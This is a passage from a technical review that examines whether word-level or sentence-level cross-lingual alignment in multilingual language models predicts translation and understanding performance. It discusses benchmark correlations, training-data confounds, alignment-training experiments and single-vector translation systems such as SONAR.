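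The difference between the tasks may also have little to do with words. SIB-200 is easy, so many languages score close together and there is less variation to predict. chrF over about a thousand sentences separates languages more finely. The Eflomal score also depends on how finely the tokeniser splits a language, and tokenisers tend to split languages with little training text the most.

### Translation out of English and into English

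Ravisankar and colleagues compared translation and understanding in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first version of their study, from April 2025, they covered 81 languages and scored translations with COMET. They measured sentence-level alignment with English from the last token and averaged it over layers.

Alignment had a correlation of .87 with the quality of translations out of English and .68 with that of translations into English. When they had the model translate Belebele passages, the correlations were lower, at .74 out of English and .57 into English. Their explanation is that a model with excellent English can write a good English sentence even when its representation of the source is poorly aligned, but has more trouble writing in a language that it aligns badly.

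COMET may account for part of the gap. When the model translates out of English, COMET has to judge output in languages such as Swahili instead of English. It is less reliable in languages with little training text, which are also the languages that Llama aligns worst. A low score for Swahili could therefore partly reflect COMET's own weakness, which would raise the correlation for translation out of English for reasons unrelated to Llama.

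Alignment predicts understanding about as well as it predicts translation. On Belebele, the correlation between accuracy and alignment was .84 with DALI and .83 with a version of MEXA calculated on the test's own text. The correlation for translation was .87, which would be hard to explain if sentence-level alignment mattered for understanding but not for translation.

Smaller tests gave less stable results. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story, the correlation for DALI was .92 across ten languages. On XCOPA it was .54 across eight, and the strict version of DALI gave −.09. The strict version failed on XCOPA because the two options for a question start with the same premise, so their hidden states are very similar. In one Italian example, the two Italian premise-option combinations had a cosine of .938 or more with each other, while the correct cross-language pairs had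 cosines of about .77. Almost no examples passed the strict version, so nearly all the scores used to compute the correlation were zero.

### Right and wrong answers within one language

Swahili and French differ in more than alignment, so comparing the two languages can't isolate its effect. Ravisankar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing questions within a single language. They took the questions that Llama answered correctly in English and divided them by whether it also answered them correctly in another language, such as Swahili. If alignment helps the model answer, the questions it got right in both languages should be aligned more often than those it got right only in English. They compared the two groups at the layer where alignment was highest overall.

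On Belebele, questions answered correctly were aligned more often than those answered incorrectly in 75 of the 81 languages, as measured by DALI. In Chinese the difference was 13 percentage points. On XStoryCloze and XCOPA, the 2025 version found no clear difference. Ravisankar and colleagues suggested that finding an answer in a passage depends on alignment while everyday reasoning does not. To check whether Belebele differed only because it has four answer options instead of two, they cut the options to three and then to two, and the difference remained.

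DALI may be too easy to pass on the other two tests. Nearly all the Hindi story questions passed the ordinary version at one layer, which leaves little room for correctly answered questions to pass more often than wrongly answered ones. The two-option version of Belebele doesn't fully settle this, because its long passages give the model more text to represent incorrectly.

Ravisankar and colleagues divided the Belebele passages by whether a passage and its translation were each other's nearest match. The aligned passages had higher average COMET scores in 75 of 81 languages for translation out of English and in 68 of 81 for translation into English. The advantage was small for most languages.

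The 2026 version of the study reaches a more positive conclusion about understanding. Questions the model answered successfully were better aligned than the others in 30 of 33 comparisons, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight. If alignment were unrelated to success, about half the comparisons should have favoured the successful questions, and one or two should have been significant by chance. The pattern is consistent, but a simple calculation would overstate how unlikely it is, because the same questions recur in several languages and the comparisons are therefore not independent.

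The 2025 version studied both understanding and translation, beginning with correlations across languages. It found no clear difference in two of its three understanding tests and took this as a sign that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. The 2026 version focuses on individual decisions in understanding tasks and adds an experiment that copies hidden states from English into other languages. The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do, because a small difference can easily fail a significance test in one language and still have the same direction in nearly all languages.

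Within-language comparisons hold the amount of training text constant, but not the questions. A long, convoluted passage is harder to represent well and harder to answer questions about, so alignment and accuracy could fall together without one causing the other. Ravisankar and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty, length and subject could differ between their groups.

### Translation scores predict understanding scores

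Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, found that a model's ranking of languages by translation quality is nearly the same as its ranking by understanding. If translation and understanding depended on different things, the two rankings might differ noticeably. The study compared 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on nine tests, to find out whether translation could stand in for other tests in languages that have none.

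For Phi-4, a decoder with 14 billion parameters, translation quality correlated at .936 with Belebele accuracy across 115 languages, and at .972 with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, across 30 languages. The median correlation across all the tests was .87 to .91 for neural translation scores, .79 for BLEU and .63 for a version of chrF. Translation quality correlated less strongly with accuracy on MGSM, a set of math problems (.72), and INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge (.62). All the translations were from English, and some of the smaller comparisons covered only three languages.

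A correlation of .936 puts a limit on what any comparison across languages can find. Suppose that word-level alignment had no correlation at all with Belebele accuracy, as the claim might seem to predict. Its correlation with translation could then be no higher than

√(1 − .936²) = .35.

Conversely, a score that correlates at .87 with translation must correlate at .64 or higher with Belebele. The first figure comes from Llama and the other from Phi-4, so this only illustrates the size of the limit. Anything that strongly predicts translation across languages will therefore predict understanding too, even if only translation uses it.

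The claim could still be true even though translation and understanding scores are closely correlated. But because they are, alignment can't correlate highly with translation scores and near zero with understanding scores. Any evidence for the claim has to come from the small part of the translation scores that understanding scores don't explain, and much of that part is noise in the tests.

### Shared text

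Some of the agreement between scores may arise because Belebele, SIB-200, the translation test and most of the alignment scores all use FLORES text. If the human translations in some language contain many errors, as Taguchi and colleagues found for Jinghpaw, a model's alignment, translation and understanding scores will all fall for that language, regardless of its abilities. The model's sentence vectors will match the English ones less well, its translations will differ more from the faulty references, and it will answer more questions wrongly because the passages are garbled.

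But shared text cannot be the whole explanation. The .90 average from Kargaran and colleagues covers alignment measured on both Bible verses and FLORES. Even if every correlation based on FLORES were 1, those based on the Bible would have to average .80. Their other two tests, MMLU and ARC, do not use FLORES passages either. Issaka and colleagues also scored translations of news texts from NTREX, a separate collection. In Phi-4, the correlation between BLEU and Belebele accuracy was between .86 and .89 for both FLORES and NTREX.

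### Training data as a common cause

A more serious problem is that models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. More French text in training would probably make a model better at translating French, understanding it and aligning it with English. All three scores would then be correlated across languages even if alignment had no effect on the other two. In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Llama 3.1 8B matched 84 per cent of FLORES sentences with their English translations in both directions for widely represented languages, but only 41 per cent for the rest. The paper attributes the difference to the richer training data of the first group.

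The standard way to adjust for a common cause is the *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two quantities would be related among cases with the same value of a third. If A is alignment, T is translation quality and D is the amount of training data, the partial correlation is

(r(A, T) − r(A, D) × r(T, D)) / √((1 − r(A, D)²) × (1 − r(T, D)²)),

where r is the ordinary correlation between two of them. The .87 that Ravisankar and colleagues found for translation out of English gives r(A, T). They did not measure the other two correlations, so suppose that both are .90. The top of the fraction is .87 − .81 = .06, the bottom is 1 − .81 = .19, and the partial correlation is about .32.

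Without adjusting for training data, alignment accounts for 76 per cent of the variation in translation quality (.87²). With the adjustment, it accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation that training data leaves unexplained (.32²). For 81 languages, the 95 per cent confidence interval around .32 runs from about .10 to .50, so some relationship would probably remain.

The partial correlation depends heavily on the assumed correlations with training data. It would be .64 if both were .80, and .04 if both were .93. Differences between tasks are just as unreliable. If both are again assumed to be .90, the correlation of .84 between alignment and Belebele accuracy shrinks to .16, half the figure for translation. This resembles the pattern expected under the claim, with alignment more important for translation, but it comes entirely from a gap of .03 between the original correlations, and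 the alignment measured is between sentences, not words.

Ravisankar and colleagues took a rougher approach, dividing their languages into 46 high-resource and 35 low-resource ones. The correlation between alignment and translation out of English was .87 in the first group and .76 in the second. For Belebele scores, it was .74 and .75. If the relationship came only from the difference between the two groups, it would have vanished within each group. But the amount of data still varies widely within each group, and German is in the same one as languages with a small fraction of its text, so data could explain the remaining correlations too.

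A finer adjustment requires data on how much text a model was trained on in each language, which the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen have not published. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. An imperfect substitute removes only part of the effect of training data, so the partial correlation comes out too high.

Script, like the amount of text, may be a common cause of alignment and scores. Philippy and colleagues classified languages by whether they have many or few resources in Common Crawl and by whether they use the Latin alphabet. Both factors independently affected how useful a language's worked examples were for questions in other languages. Surprisingly, languages with fewer resources and non-Latin scripts supplied the more useful examples. More text therefore does not improve everything, and adjusting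 for it alone would not remove the effect of script.

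## Training a model to align words or sentences

Adjusting for training data is hard, but researchers can change alignment directly instead. They train a model further so that its representations of translated words or sentences move closer together, then compare its test scores before and after. If translation depends on word matches and understanding does not, training that aligns words should improve translation and do little for understanding.

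Most of these experiments use a *contrastive loss*. A loss is a number that training reduces step by step, and this one is low when a sentence is closer to its translation than to the other sentences in the same batch. If u is the vector of a sentence and v that of its translation,

loss = −log( exp(s(u, v)) / Σ exp(s(u, w)) ),

where s is the cosine and w runs over v and all the other sentences in the batch. Suppose "The fast train is late" has a cosine of .9 with its French translation and .5 with each of two unrelated sentences. The fraction is .43 and the loss is .85. If the two unrelated cosines fall to −.5, the loss drops to .40, although the sentence is no closer to its translation. The loss therefore rewards spreading unrelated sentences apart as well as bringing translations together. Many versions divide each cosine by a small number, the *temperature*, which magnifies the differences.

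### Seven ways of training XLM-R

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze, in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained XLM-R on about 100,000 sentence pairs in German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Korean–Kazakh. They tried all seven combinations of three training objectives. The sentence objective is the contrastive loss above. The masked-word objective is XLM-R's original training task, predicting hidden words, and does not directly reward alignment.

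They call the remaining objective "token-level", and they adapted it from *On Learning Universal Representations Across Languages* (2020). Its formula is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log( exp(s(q, e(w))) / (exp(s(q, e(w))) + Σ exp(s(q, e(x)))) ),

where w runs over the n different words in a sentence and its translation, x over a sample of words that occur in neither, and e gives a word's starting vector. In the 2020 version, q is the final hidden state of the special token at the start of the joined pair. The loss is low if q lies close to "fast", "late", "rapide" and "retard" all at once. Nothing in it favours matching "fast" with "rapide" over matching it with "retard". It treats the two sentences as a single bag of words.

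After this training, Veitsman and colleagues taught each model two tasks in English and tested it in nine other languages. The tasks were topic classification with SIB-200 and part-of-speech tagging, in which the model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They taught each task in two ways, training either the output layer alone or the whole model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as a range over the four language pairs.

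| Objective | Topics, output layer | Topics, whole model | Tagging, output layer | Tagging, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | +10 to +15 | −1 to 0 | +1 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Token only | −20 to −6 | −4 to −2 | −9 to +1 | −3 to +1 |
| Masked-word only | −4 to +2 | 0 to +1 | +6 to +10 | −2 to +2 |
| All three | +10 to +13 | −1 to +1 | −4 to −1 | 0 to +4 |

Without alignment training, XLM-R scored 72 on topics when only the output layer was trained and 88 when the whole model was trained. The sentence objective raised the first score to between 82 and 87, close to the second. When the whole model was trained on the task, nearly all the effects of alignment training shrank to a few points. Small differences in the table mean little, because Veitsman and colleagues repeated the task training with three random seeds but ran the alignment training only once for each combination.

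The topic results give the claim little support. Aligning sentences helped understanding and aligning "tokens" hurt it, but the token objective on its own does not seem to have aligned words. At layer 8, words and sentences generally moved closer to their translations, except after training with the token objective alone. That objective also worsened sentence retrieval on FLORES, where the share of sentences with their translation among the five nearest candidates fell by .67 for Kazakh and English, .58 for Korean and English, and .09 for German and English. Damaged sentence vectors would be expected to lower topic scores, so the drop is not good evidence about word-level alignment.

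The experiment could not test translation because XLM-R does not generate text. Veitsman and colleagues mention two possible extensions, testing decoders and replacing the token objective with one based on bilingual dictionaries.

### Gradient compatibility

Why did better alignment so often fail to help? Veitsman and colleagues looked for the answer in the *gradients* of the losses. A gradient lists, for every parameter in the model, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If g is the gradient of the alignment loss, h the gradient of the task loss and η the size of the step, one step of alignment training changes the task loss by about

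−η ‖g‖ ‖h‖ cos(g, h).

If the cosine between the alignment and task gradients is positive, a training step that improves alignment also lowers the task loss. If it is negative, the step raises the task loss, and if it is close to zero, the gradients are nearly orthogonal and the task loss stays about the same.

The gradients of the sentence objective had cosines of .12 to .18 with those of topic classification and −.10 to −.01 with those of tagging. Over all seven combinations, the cosines for tagging stayed between −.10 and .10, except for one of −.78. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that the effect of alignment training depends on whether its gradients suit the task, and that the closeness of the representations is a poor guide to that effect.

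The gradients explain less than this suggests. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions have a cosine very close to zero, so a cosine near zero suggests that two objectives have little to do with each other, and only a clearly negative one suggests conflict. A gradient also describes only one small step, while the alignment training took thousands, and the cosines don't track the gains. Masked-word training alone gave the largest improvements in tagging, 6 to 10 points with the output layer trained, but its cosines with tagging were only −.02 to .08. When Veitsman and colleagues added masked-word training to the sentence objective, the cosine with topic classification fell to between −.03 and .03, but the gain on that task was still 11 to 15 points.

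### Training on real word pairs

Researchers were already training encoders on word pairs such as "fast" and "rapide" before the bag-of-words experiment, a method they call *realignment*. The usual loss has the same contrastive form as the sentence loss, but u and v are the hidden states of a word and its translation, and w runs over the other words in the batch.

Early reports on realignment were encouraging, but Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, tested it more strictly, training on a million sentence pairs and running each method with several random seeds on four datasets and tasks. Their contrastive loss did better than earlier methods, but realignment did not improve performance overall.

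One possible reason was the quality of the word pairs used for realignment. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs from FastAlign with pairs from a bilingual dictionary. XLM-R's average tagging accuracy was 78.8 per cent without realignment, 78.6 with FastAlign pairs and 79.9 with dictionary pairs.

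The same study found a strong correlation between word-level alignment and transfer on XNLI, but its realignment experiments gave little evidence that understanding depends heavily on word matches. Across four encoders, five languages and five random seeds, the strong word-level score had a rank correlation of .82 to .92 with transfer, depending on the layer and on whether alignment was measured before or after the task training. When Gaschi and colleagues realigned the words before training on XNLI, average accuracy was almost unchanged in the smallest model (64.2 to 64.3) and fell in mBERT (69.7 to 68.7) and XLM-R (74.0 to 72.7). Realigning the words and training on XNLI at the same time gave gains of less than a point.

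They also found that training a model on a task can change its alignment. Training XLM-R Large on English XNLI multiplied its English–Arabic word alignment score at the last layer by about 26, from a very low start, although the training included no Arabic. Training mBERT on English tagging cut the same score by 90 per cent.

*ALIGNFREEZE* (Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the word-pair training with up to 34 languages and added a test of finding the answer to a question in a passage. The table gives average scores before and after realignment with dictionary pairs.

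| | Tagging | Finding names | XNLI | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilmBERT | 73.8 → 77.6 | 82.5 → 84.7 | 60.1 → 61.6 | 38.1 → 39.3 |
| mBERT | 77.0 → 79.6 | 85.7 → 86.4 | 66.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 52.9 |
| XLM-R | 80.9 → 81.3 | 84.9 → 85.3 | 73.9 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 59.4 |

Realignment helped tagging most and question answering least, and the benefits shrank as the models got better. Bakos and colleagues suspected that realignment overwrites useful information in the lower layers. When they froze the lower half of XLM-R during realignment, tagging rose to 81.7 and XNLI recovered to 73.6, still slightly below the original model's score.

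This is better evidence than the bag-of-words experiment for the half of the claim about understanding, because the training matched actual words. In the strongest of the three models, closer word matches did not improve results on the two tests of understanding. However, the smaller models gained a little on XNLI, and any harm from overwriting would hide a benefit from better word matches. The half of the claim about translation remained untested, since these models are also encoders.

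### Changing alignment through the vocabulary

Changing the tokeniser can also change alignment, even if the training objective stays the same. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 decoders from scratch, each with about a billion parameters. Of these, 23 learned one language and 16 learned English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The tokenisers covered 419, 20, five or two languages, and those covering fewer gave each language a fairer share of the vocabulary.

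For English and German, MEXA first reached .90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the other three. Models with fairer vocabularies also predict text better, which might have explained the difference, so von Rad and colleagues used a statistical comparison of checkpoints of equal quality. About three quarters of the effect on alignment remained.

They then asked whether a model gains more from learning English alongside, say, French when the two are better aligned. Their measure of transfer compares a bilingual model with a monolingual one that has seen the same amount of French:

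transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono,

where L is the loss on unseen French text. If the monolingual model has a loss of 1.00 and the bilingual model .98, transfer is 2 per cent. A negative value means that the second language did harm. Von Rad and colleagues measured loss per byte, because tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens.

Averaged over the four pairs, transfer from English into the other language was −.19 per cent with the 419-language tokeniser and between −.65 and −.69 per cent with the fairer ones. Transfer into English was between −2.3 and −3.1 per cent. Chance could explain the differences between tokenisers. The language pair mattered more. French gained most from English, German was about neutral, and Arabic and Chinese did worse than in monolingual models. Von Rad and colleagues call this an alignment–transfer dissociation.

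The result is narrow for several reasons. Alignment in the upper layers was high with every tokeniser, so if transfer depends on those layers, there was little to gain. By the time of the comparison, each model had also been trained on about 11 billion tokens of the language in question, and transfer matters most for languages with far less text. Loss on ordinary text measures how well a model predicts the next word, not how well it translates or understands as the standard tests define it. Von Rad and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

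Another cross-lingual measure changed besides the MEXA scores. Von Rad and colleagues took facts that a model knew in both English and French and found the 100 units inside its layers that contributed most to the answer in each language. They asked each question in French and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell when they switched off the English units, and how far it fell when they switched off the French units. Because some units matter for any factual question, they subtracted from each figure the fall caused by switching off units tied to a different fact. If the English units cause a fall of 4, the French ones a fall of 5, and the units for other facts a fall of 3 in both cases, the shared portion is (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5.

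This portion was higher with the two-language tokenisers than with the 419-language tokeniser, rising from .34 to .56 for French, from .10 to .33 for Arabic and from .51 to .61 for German, with little change for Chinese. Models with better-aligned sentences therefore shared more of their stored facts between languages, but they did not benefit more from learning a second language.

### Aligning sentences in decoders

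In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a task in a few languages and tested them in others. For a second version of each model, they alternated task training steps with steps that applied a contrastive loss to the average hidden states of parallel sentences at the middle layer.

The tasks included translation and slot filling, in which a model picks out the details of a request to a voice assistant, such as the time in "wake me at nine". The table gives scores for languages left out of the task training, first for models trained only on the task and then for models trained with the alignment loss as well. The retrieval scores are averages over layers and language pairs.

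| | Sentence retrieval | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, slot filling (F1) | 39.4 → 73.2 | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen, slot filling (F1) | 20.9 → 20.5 | 53.5 → 55.3 |
| Llama, translation out of English (COMET) | 55.3 → 84.5 | 79.6 → 80.7 |
| Qwen, translation out of English (COMET) | 38.8 → 75.6 | 76.9 → 76.9 |

For Llama, retrieval scores, which measure alignment, rose along with task scores. Qwen improved at slot filling without better retrieval, and in the translation experiment its retrieval almost doubled without any improvement in translation. Neither Qwen result would be expected if better alignment scores caused the task gains. The average retrieval score for slot filling may hide differences between languages, since it covers 20 languages and the loss directly aligned only five of them with English. The retrieval scores in the translation experiment are also too high, because the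 test sentences overlap with the training data.

The choice of layer for the loss affected the results. When Liu and Niehues applied it to layer 8 of Llama, slot filling in new languages fell to 58.0, below the score without alignment. In a third task, extracting names from longer texts into a fixed format, alignment raised the score by half a point in new languages and lowered it by one point in the languages with task training.

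Llama's gain in translation is modest evidence that sentence-level alignment helps translation. The experiment did not include a version trained to align words, so it cannot show which level matters more for translation.

In *AlignX*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added two losses to ordinary next-word training on translation examples. One is a contrastive loss at an intermediate layer, and the other, at the last layer, trains the model to mark whether two sentences are in the same language. They then trained the models on general instructions, and also trained a control on the same data without the two losses. Average BLEU over ten languages rose by up to 4.8 points compared with the original models.

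| | Original model | Same data, no alignment losses | With alignment losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.8 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on translation, which the control did without the alignment losses. Only Llama 2 gained nearly a full point from adding those losses, and two models did slightly worse with them.

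A smaller experiment with LLaMA 7B in five European languages shows the risk of aligning too much more clearly. With the contrastive loss but not the language-matching loss, 12.6 per cent of translations came out in the wrong language, compared with 4.2 per cent with both losses and 4.9 per cent with language matching alone. Aligning sentences across languages seems to weaken the information a decoder uses to choose its output language. XNLI accuracy was about 36 per cent in every version, hardly better than guessing among three labels, so the experiment does not show how alignment affects understanding.

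*Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (He, Park and colleagues, 2026) aligns the text that a model writes in different languages while solving maths and science problems. A *soft token* is the average of the vocabulary entries' vectors, weighted by the probability that the model gives each entry as the next token. If a model gives "rapide" a probability of .7 and "fast" .3, the soft token lies between their two vectors. The method averages the soft tokens over an entire response and trains the model to bring the average for each language close to the average for the English response. Although the title refers to tokens, the method aligns whole responses, without pairing individual words across languages.

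On four sets of problems in seven languages, Qwen3 4B's average accuracy was 38.9 per cent before training, 45.7 after ordinary training on worked solutions and 48.3 with the alignment loss added. The largest gain over ordinary training on one set was 3.8 points. Swahili benefited most, and its MGSM accuracy rose from 47.2 to 53.5 per cent. Doubling the chosen weight on the alignment loss lowered average MGSM accuracy to 69.3 per cent, below the untrained model's 74.0.

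He and colleagues also tried the two earlier methods on the same problems. The middle-layer loss of Liu and Niehues averaged 46.3 per cent and AlignX 46.1, compared with 45.7 for ordinary training. On the larger Qwen3 8B, the middle-layer loss averaged 69.0, while AlignX and ordinary training both averaged 68.7. These gains are small, though He and colleagues may not have tuned the methods as carefully as their inventors did.

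Other recent work is more favourable to sentence-level training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several subnetworks and a router that chooses which of them process each token. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) describes training a model so that its average routing choices for a sentence resemble those for the sentence's translation. The hidden states also became more similar, and scores on a range of multilingual tests rose overall. The paper lists the loss of token-level information as an unsolved problem. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that more similar representations across languages are associated with more transfer in translation systems, and proposes an extra loss that rewards similarity. It suggests that aligning languages during a model's original training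 might work better than aligning them afterwards, when it may be too late.

In *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026), Llama 3 8B learns to predict the words of a translation from a single vector for the source sentence, much as the systems restricted to one vector do. This improved alignment and the prediction of ordinary text in a more balanced way than training on translation examples did. Because the vector represents a sentence and the targets are words, the method mixes the two levels, and a gain could come from either.

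### What a gain can show

When training raises both an alignment score and a task score, this does not prove that the first gain caused the second, because the training changes more than alignment. It exposes the model to additional text, which is why the control in *AlignX* matters. A contrastive loss also spreads unrelated sentences apart, which could make topics easier to tell apart even within English. Liu and Niehues found that aligning only German and English raised Llama's average retrieval among 20 languages from 39.1 to 71.9 per cent. An effect this broad suggests that the loss reorganised the sentence vectors in general. Veitsman and colleagues tested topic classification only in languages other than English, so their gains of 10 to 15 points could also come from this reorganisation. A useful control would apply the contrastive loss to pairs of English paraphrases, which would spread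 the vectors without showing the model any translation.

Alignment can also rise as a by-product of learning a task. Training Qwen3 4B on worked solutions, without any alignment loss, raised the similarity of its last-layer hidden states across languages from .14 to .30, and its accuracy also rose.

When alignment rises but performance stays the same, as with Qwen's translations or the fairer vocabularies, the added alignment was not enough to improve that model's performance. The model may still need the alignment it already had. Testing that requires reducing alignment, which the bag-of-words objective did by accident. It severely damaged sentence retrieval for several languages, yet topic classification scores fell by only 2 to 4 points when Veitsman and colleagues then trained the whole model on that task. The task may need little sentence-level alignment, or the task training may have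 restored the lost alignment, just as English XNLI examples raised the alignment of XLM-R Large.

A direct test of the claim would train three copies of one decoder on the same parallel text, one with a loss on dictionary word pairs, one with a loss on whole sentences, and one with neither loss. Researchers would measure W and S in each copy and score it on FLORES translation and Belebele reading comprehension. If the claim is right, the word-pair copy should improve more in translation than in reading comprehension, and only the sentence copy should improve in reading comprehension.

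## Translating and answering from a single sentence vector

Alignment training tends to change word-level and sentence-level alignment together. Researchers can separate the two more sharply by restricting what passes from the source sentence to the translation. If a decoder receives only one vector for the whole of "The fast train is late", it has no hidden state for "fast" to look up when it writes "rapide". If translation depends on word-level alignment and understanding depends on sentence-level alignment, this restriction should hurt translation but not understanding.

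### Early translators and the origin of attention

The first neural translators were built with this restriction. An encoder network read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a vector of fixed length, and a decoder network wrote the translation from that vector. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, trained such a system on English sentences of up to 30 words and their French translations. On news text it scored 13.9 BLEU, while Moses, a conventional system that pieces translations together from stored phrases, scored 33.3. The gap was much smaller on sentences of 10 to 20 words with no words outside the system's vocabulary, where the neural system scored 27.0 and Moses 35.4.

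The translation of a long sentence could lose the original topic entirely. One English sentence about balancing access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools became a French sentence about children's rights and a blood-collection company. Cho and colleagues suspected that a fixed-length vector has too little capacity for a long sentence, so the network drops some topics to keep others.

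The length of the training sentences limited these systems, as well as the capacity of the vector. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that they did particularly badly on sentences longer than those in their training data, and that splitting long sentences into clauses helped. When Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) raised the limit on training sentences from 30 words to 50 in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, the score of a single-vector system rose from 13.9 to 17.8, although the vector was no larger.

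Their main proposal was to let the decoder look back at the source. The encoder keeps a hidden state h(j) for each source word j. Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder gives each source word a score e(i, j) for how well it fits what comes next, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(i, j) = exp(e(i, j)) / Σ exp(e(i, k)),

where k runs over all the source words. It then writes word i with the help of the weighted sum

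c(i) = Σ α(i, j) h(j).

To write "rapide", a decoder might give "fast" a weight of .8 and "train" a weight of .15. Attention in translation began with weights like these, which Bahdanau and colleagues called a soft alignment between words. A soft alignment is useful because matching single words is often not enough. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the decoder has to use "man" as well as "the", since the form of the French article depends on the noun.

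With attention, the score for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words rose from 17.8 to 26.8, and it did not drop on sentences of 50 words or more. The comparison favours attention somewhat, because the new encoder also read each sentence in both directions and had twice as many units. Later single-vector systems also did better. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a deep model without attention that beat a shallower one at nearly all lengths, but on long sentences it still scored lower than its counterpart with attention.

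### Storing a sentence and choosing from it

A single vector limits how much information the decoder receives and prevents it from attending to different parts of the sentence. Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, trained English–German systems whose designs separate these two limits. The encoder stores each sentence in a fixed number of parts, each a different weighted average of the hidden states. In one design, the decoder attends to the parts and can weight them differently for each word it generates. In the other, it receives all the parts, unweighted, at every step.

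The table gives BLEU scores for representations that always contain 600 numbers in total. A system with ordinary attention to every source word scored 36.2.

| Parts | Decoder chooses among parts | Decoder receives everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0 | not tested |
| 3 | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 33.2 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| 12 | 33.4 | 29.1 |

Dividing the same 600 numbers into more parts raised the score by more than seven points, and most of the gain depended on letting the decoder select among the parts. This is good evidence that selective access to the source helps translation, but the parts are not words, and the effect was smaller in English–Czech systems trained on far more text. With 1,000 numbers divided into four parts, those systems scored 17.1 when the decoder could select among the parts and 16.1 when it received all of them, compared with 22.2 for ordinary attention.

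Cífka and Bojar also tested the stored English sentences on 17 classification and similarity tasks. The better a system translated, the worse its representations tended to do. This result resembles the claim about word matches, since the feature that helped translation did not help understanding. But the tasks were all in English, so they don't show whether a French sentence is easier to classify when its representation is close to that of its English translation.

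*Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge* (2018) reports a smaller loss in translation quality for a similar design with ten parts. Two-language systems without the restriction were slightly better in almost every case.

### SONAR

In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) went back to encoding each sentence as a single vector, now for 200 languages. They started from NLLB 1B, a translation model whose decoder attends to every source token. They averaged the encoder's outputs into one vector, gave the decoder only that vector, and continued training on translation.

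They also tried adding other objectives, including copying, where the decoder reproduces a sentence in its original language, and a penalty on the distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. The final system combines translation with small amounts of the distance penalty and of a harder copying task that starts from a corrupted sentence. The table gives average BLEU on FLORES-200. The last column is the error rate in finding a sentence's English translation when the candidates include altered copies of English sentences, for example with a name or number changed.

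| | Into English | Out of English | Copying | Search errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 33.2 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| With copying | 17.6 | 18.6 | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| With distance penalty | 31.7 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 14.3 |
| Final SONAR | 32.7 | 21.6 | 41.7 | 15.2 |
| NLLB 1B, full access | 35.2 | 24.9 | 39.0 | 49.6 |

The restriction lowered the final system's scores by 2.5 points into English and 3.3 points out of English, about 7 and 13 per cent of NLLB's scores. On COMET, where paraphrases can also score well, the gap was a point or less in both directions. The vector may therefore lose more of the wording than of the meaning, although the COMET figures cover only 89 languages, mostly the better-resourced ones.

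Copying shows that one vector can hold almost every word of a sentence. But the system that copied best was the worst at translating into English, and its sentence vectors no longer matched those of their translations. It seems to have stored French words as French, in a form that the decoder could not easily turn into English. Translation needed a form of storage that the languages share, which is close to sentence-level alignment. The distance penalty reduced search errors but also lowered translation scores by about a point, so more alignment did not always improve translation.

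When SONAR reconstructed a long FLORES sentence about diabetes research, it kept the names Dr Ehud Ur, Dalhousie University and Halifax, Nova Scotia, but replaced "cautioned" with "warned" and "early days" with "early stages". Exact names can therefore survive in a single vector, though some of the detail may come from the decoder, which Duquenne and colleagues warn can restore missing information from what it has learned about language. For example, a decoder that has learned where Dalhousie University is could supply Halifax.

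### The gap in 2026

In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) built OmniSONAR, a successor to SONAR, from a small Llama model and trained it on more than 4,200 language varieties. Its decoder learned to translate first from every source token, then from the sentence vector alone. In translation from 200 languages into English, it scored 55.4 on chrF, compared with 55.8 for the three-billion-parameter NLLB and 52.4 for Gemma 3 27B. On xCOMET, a metric related to COMET, it scored .878, compared with .849 for the larger NLLB.

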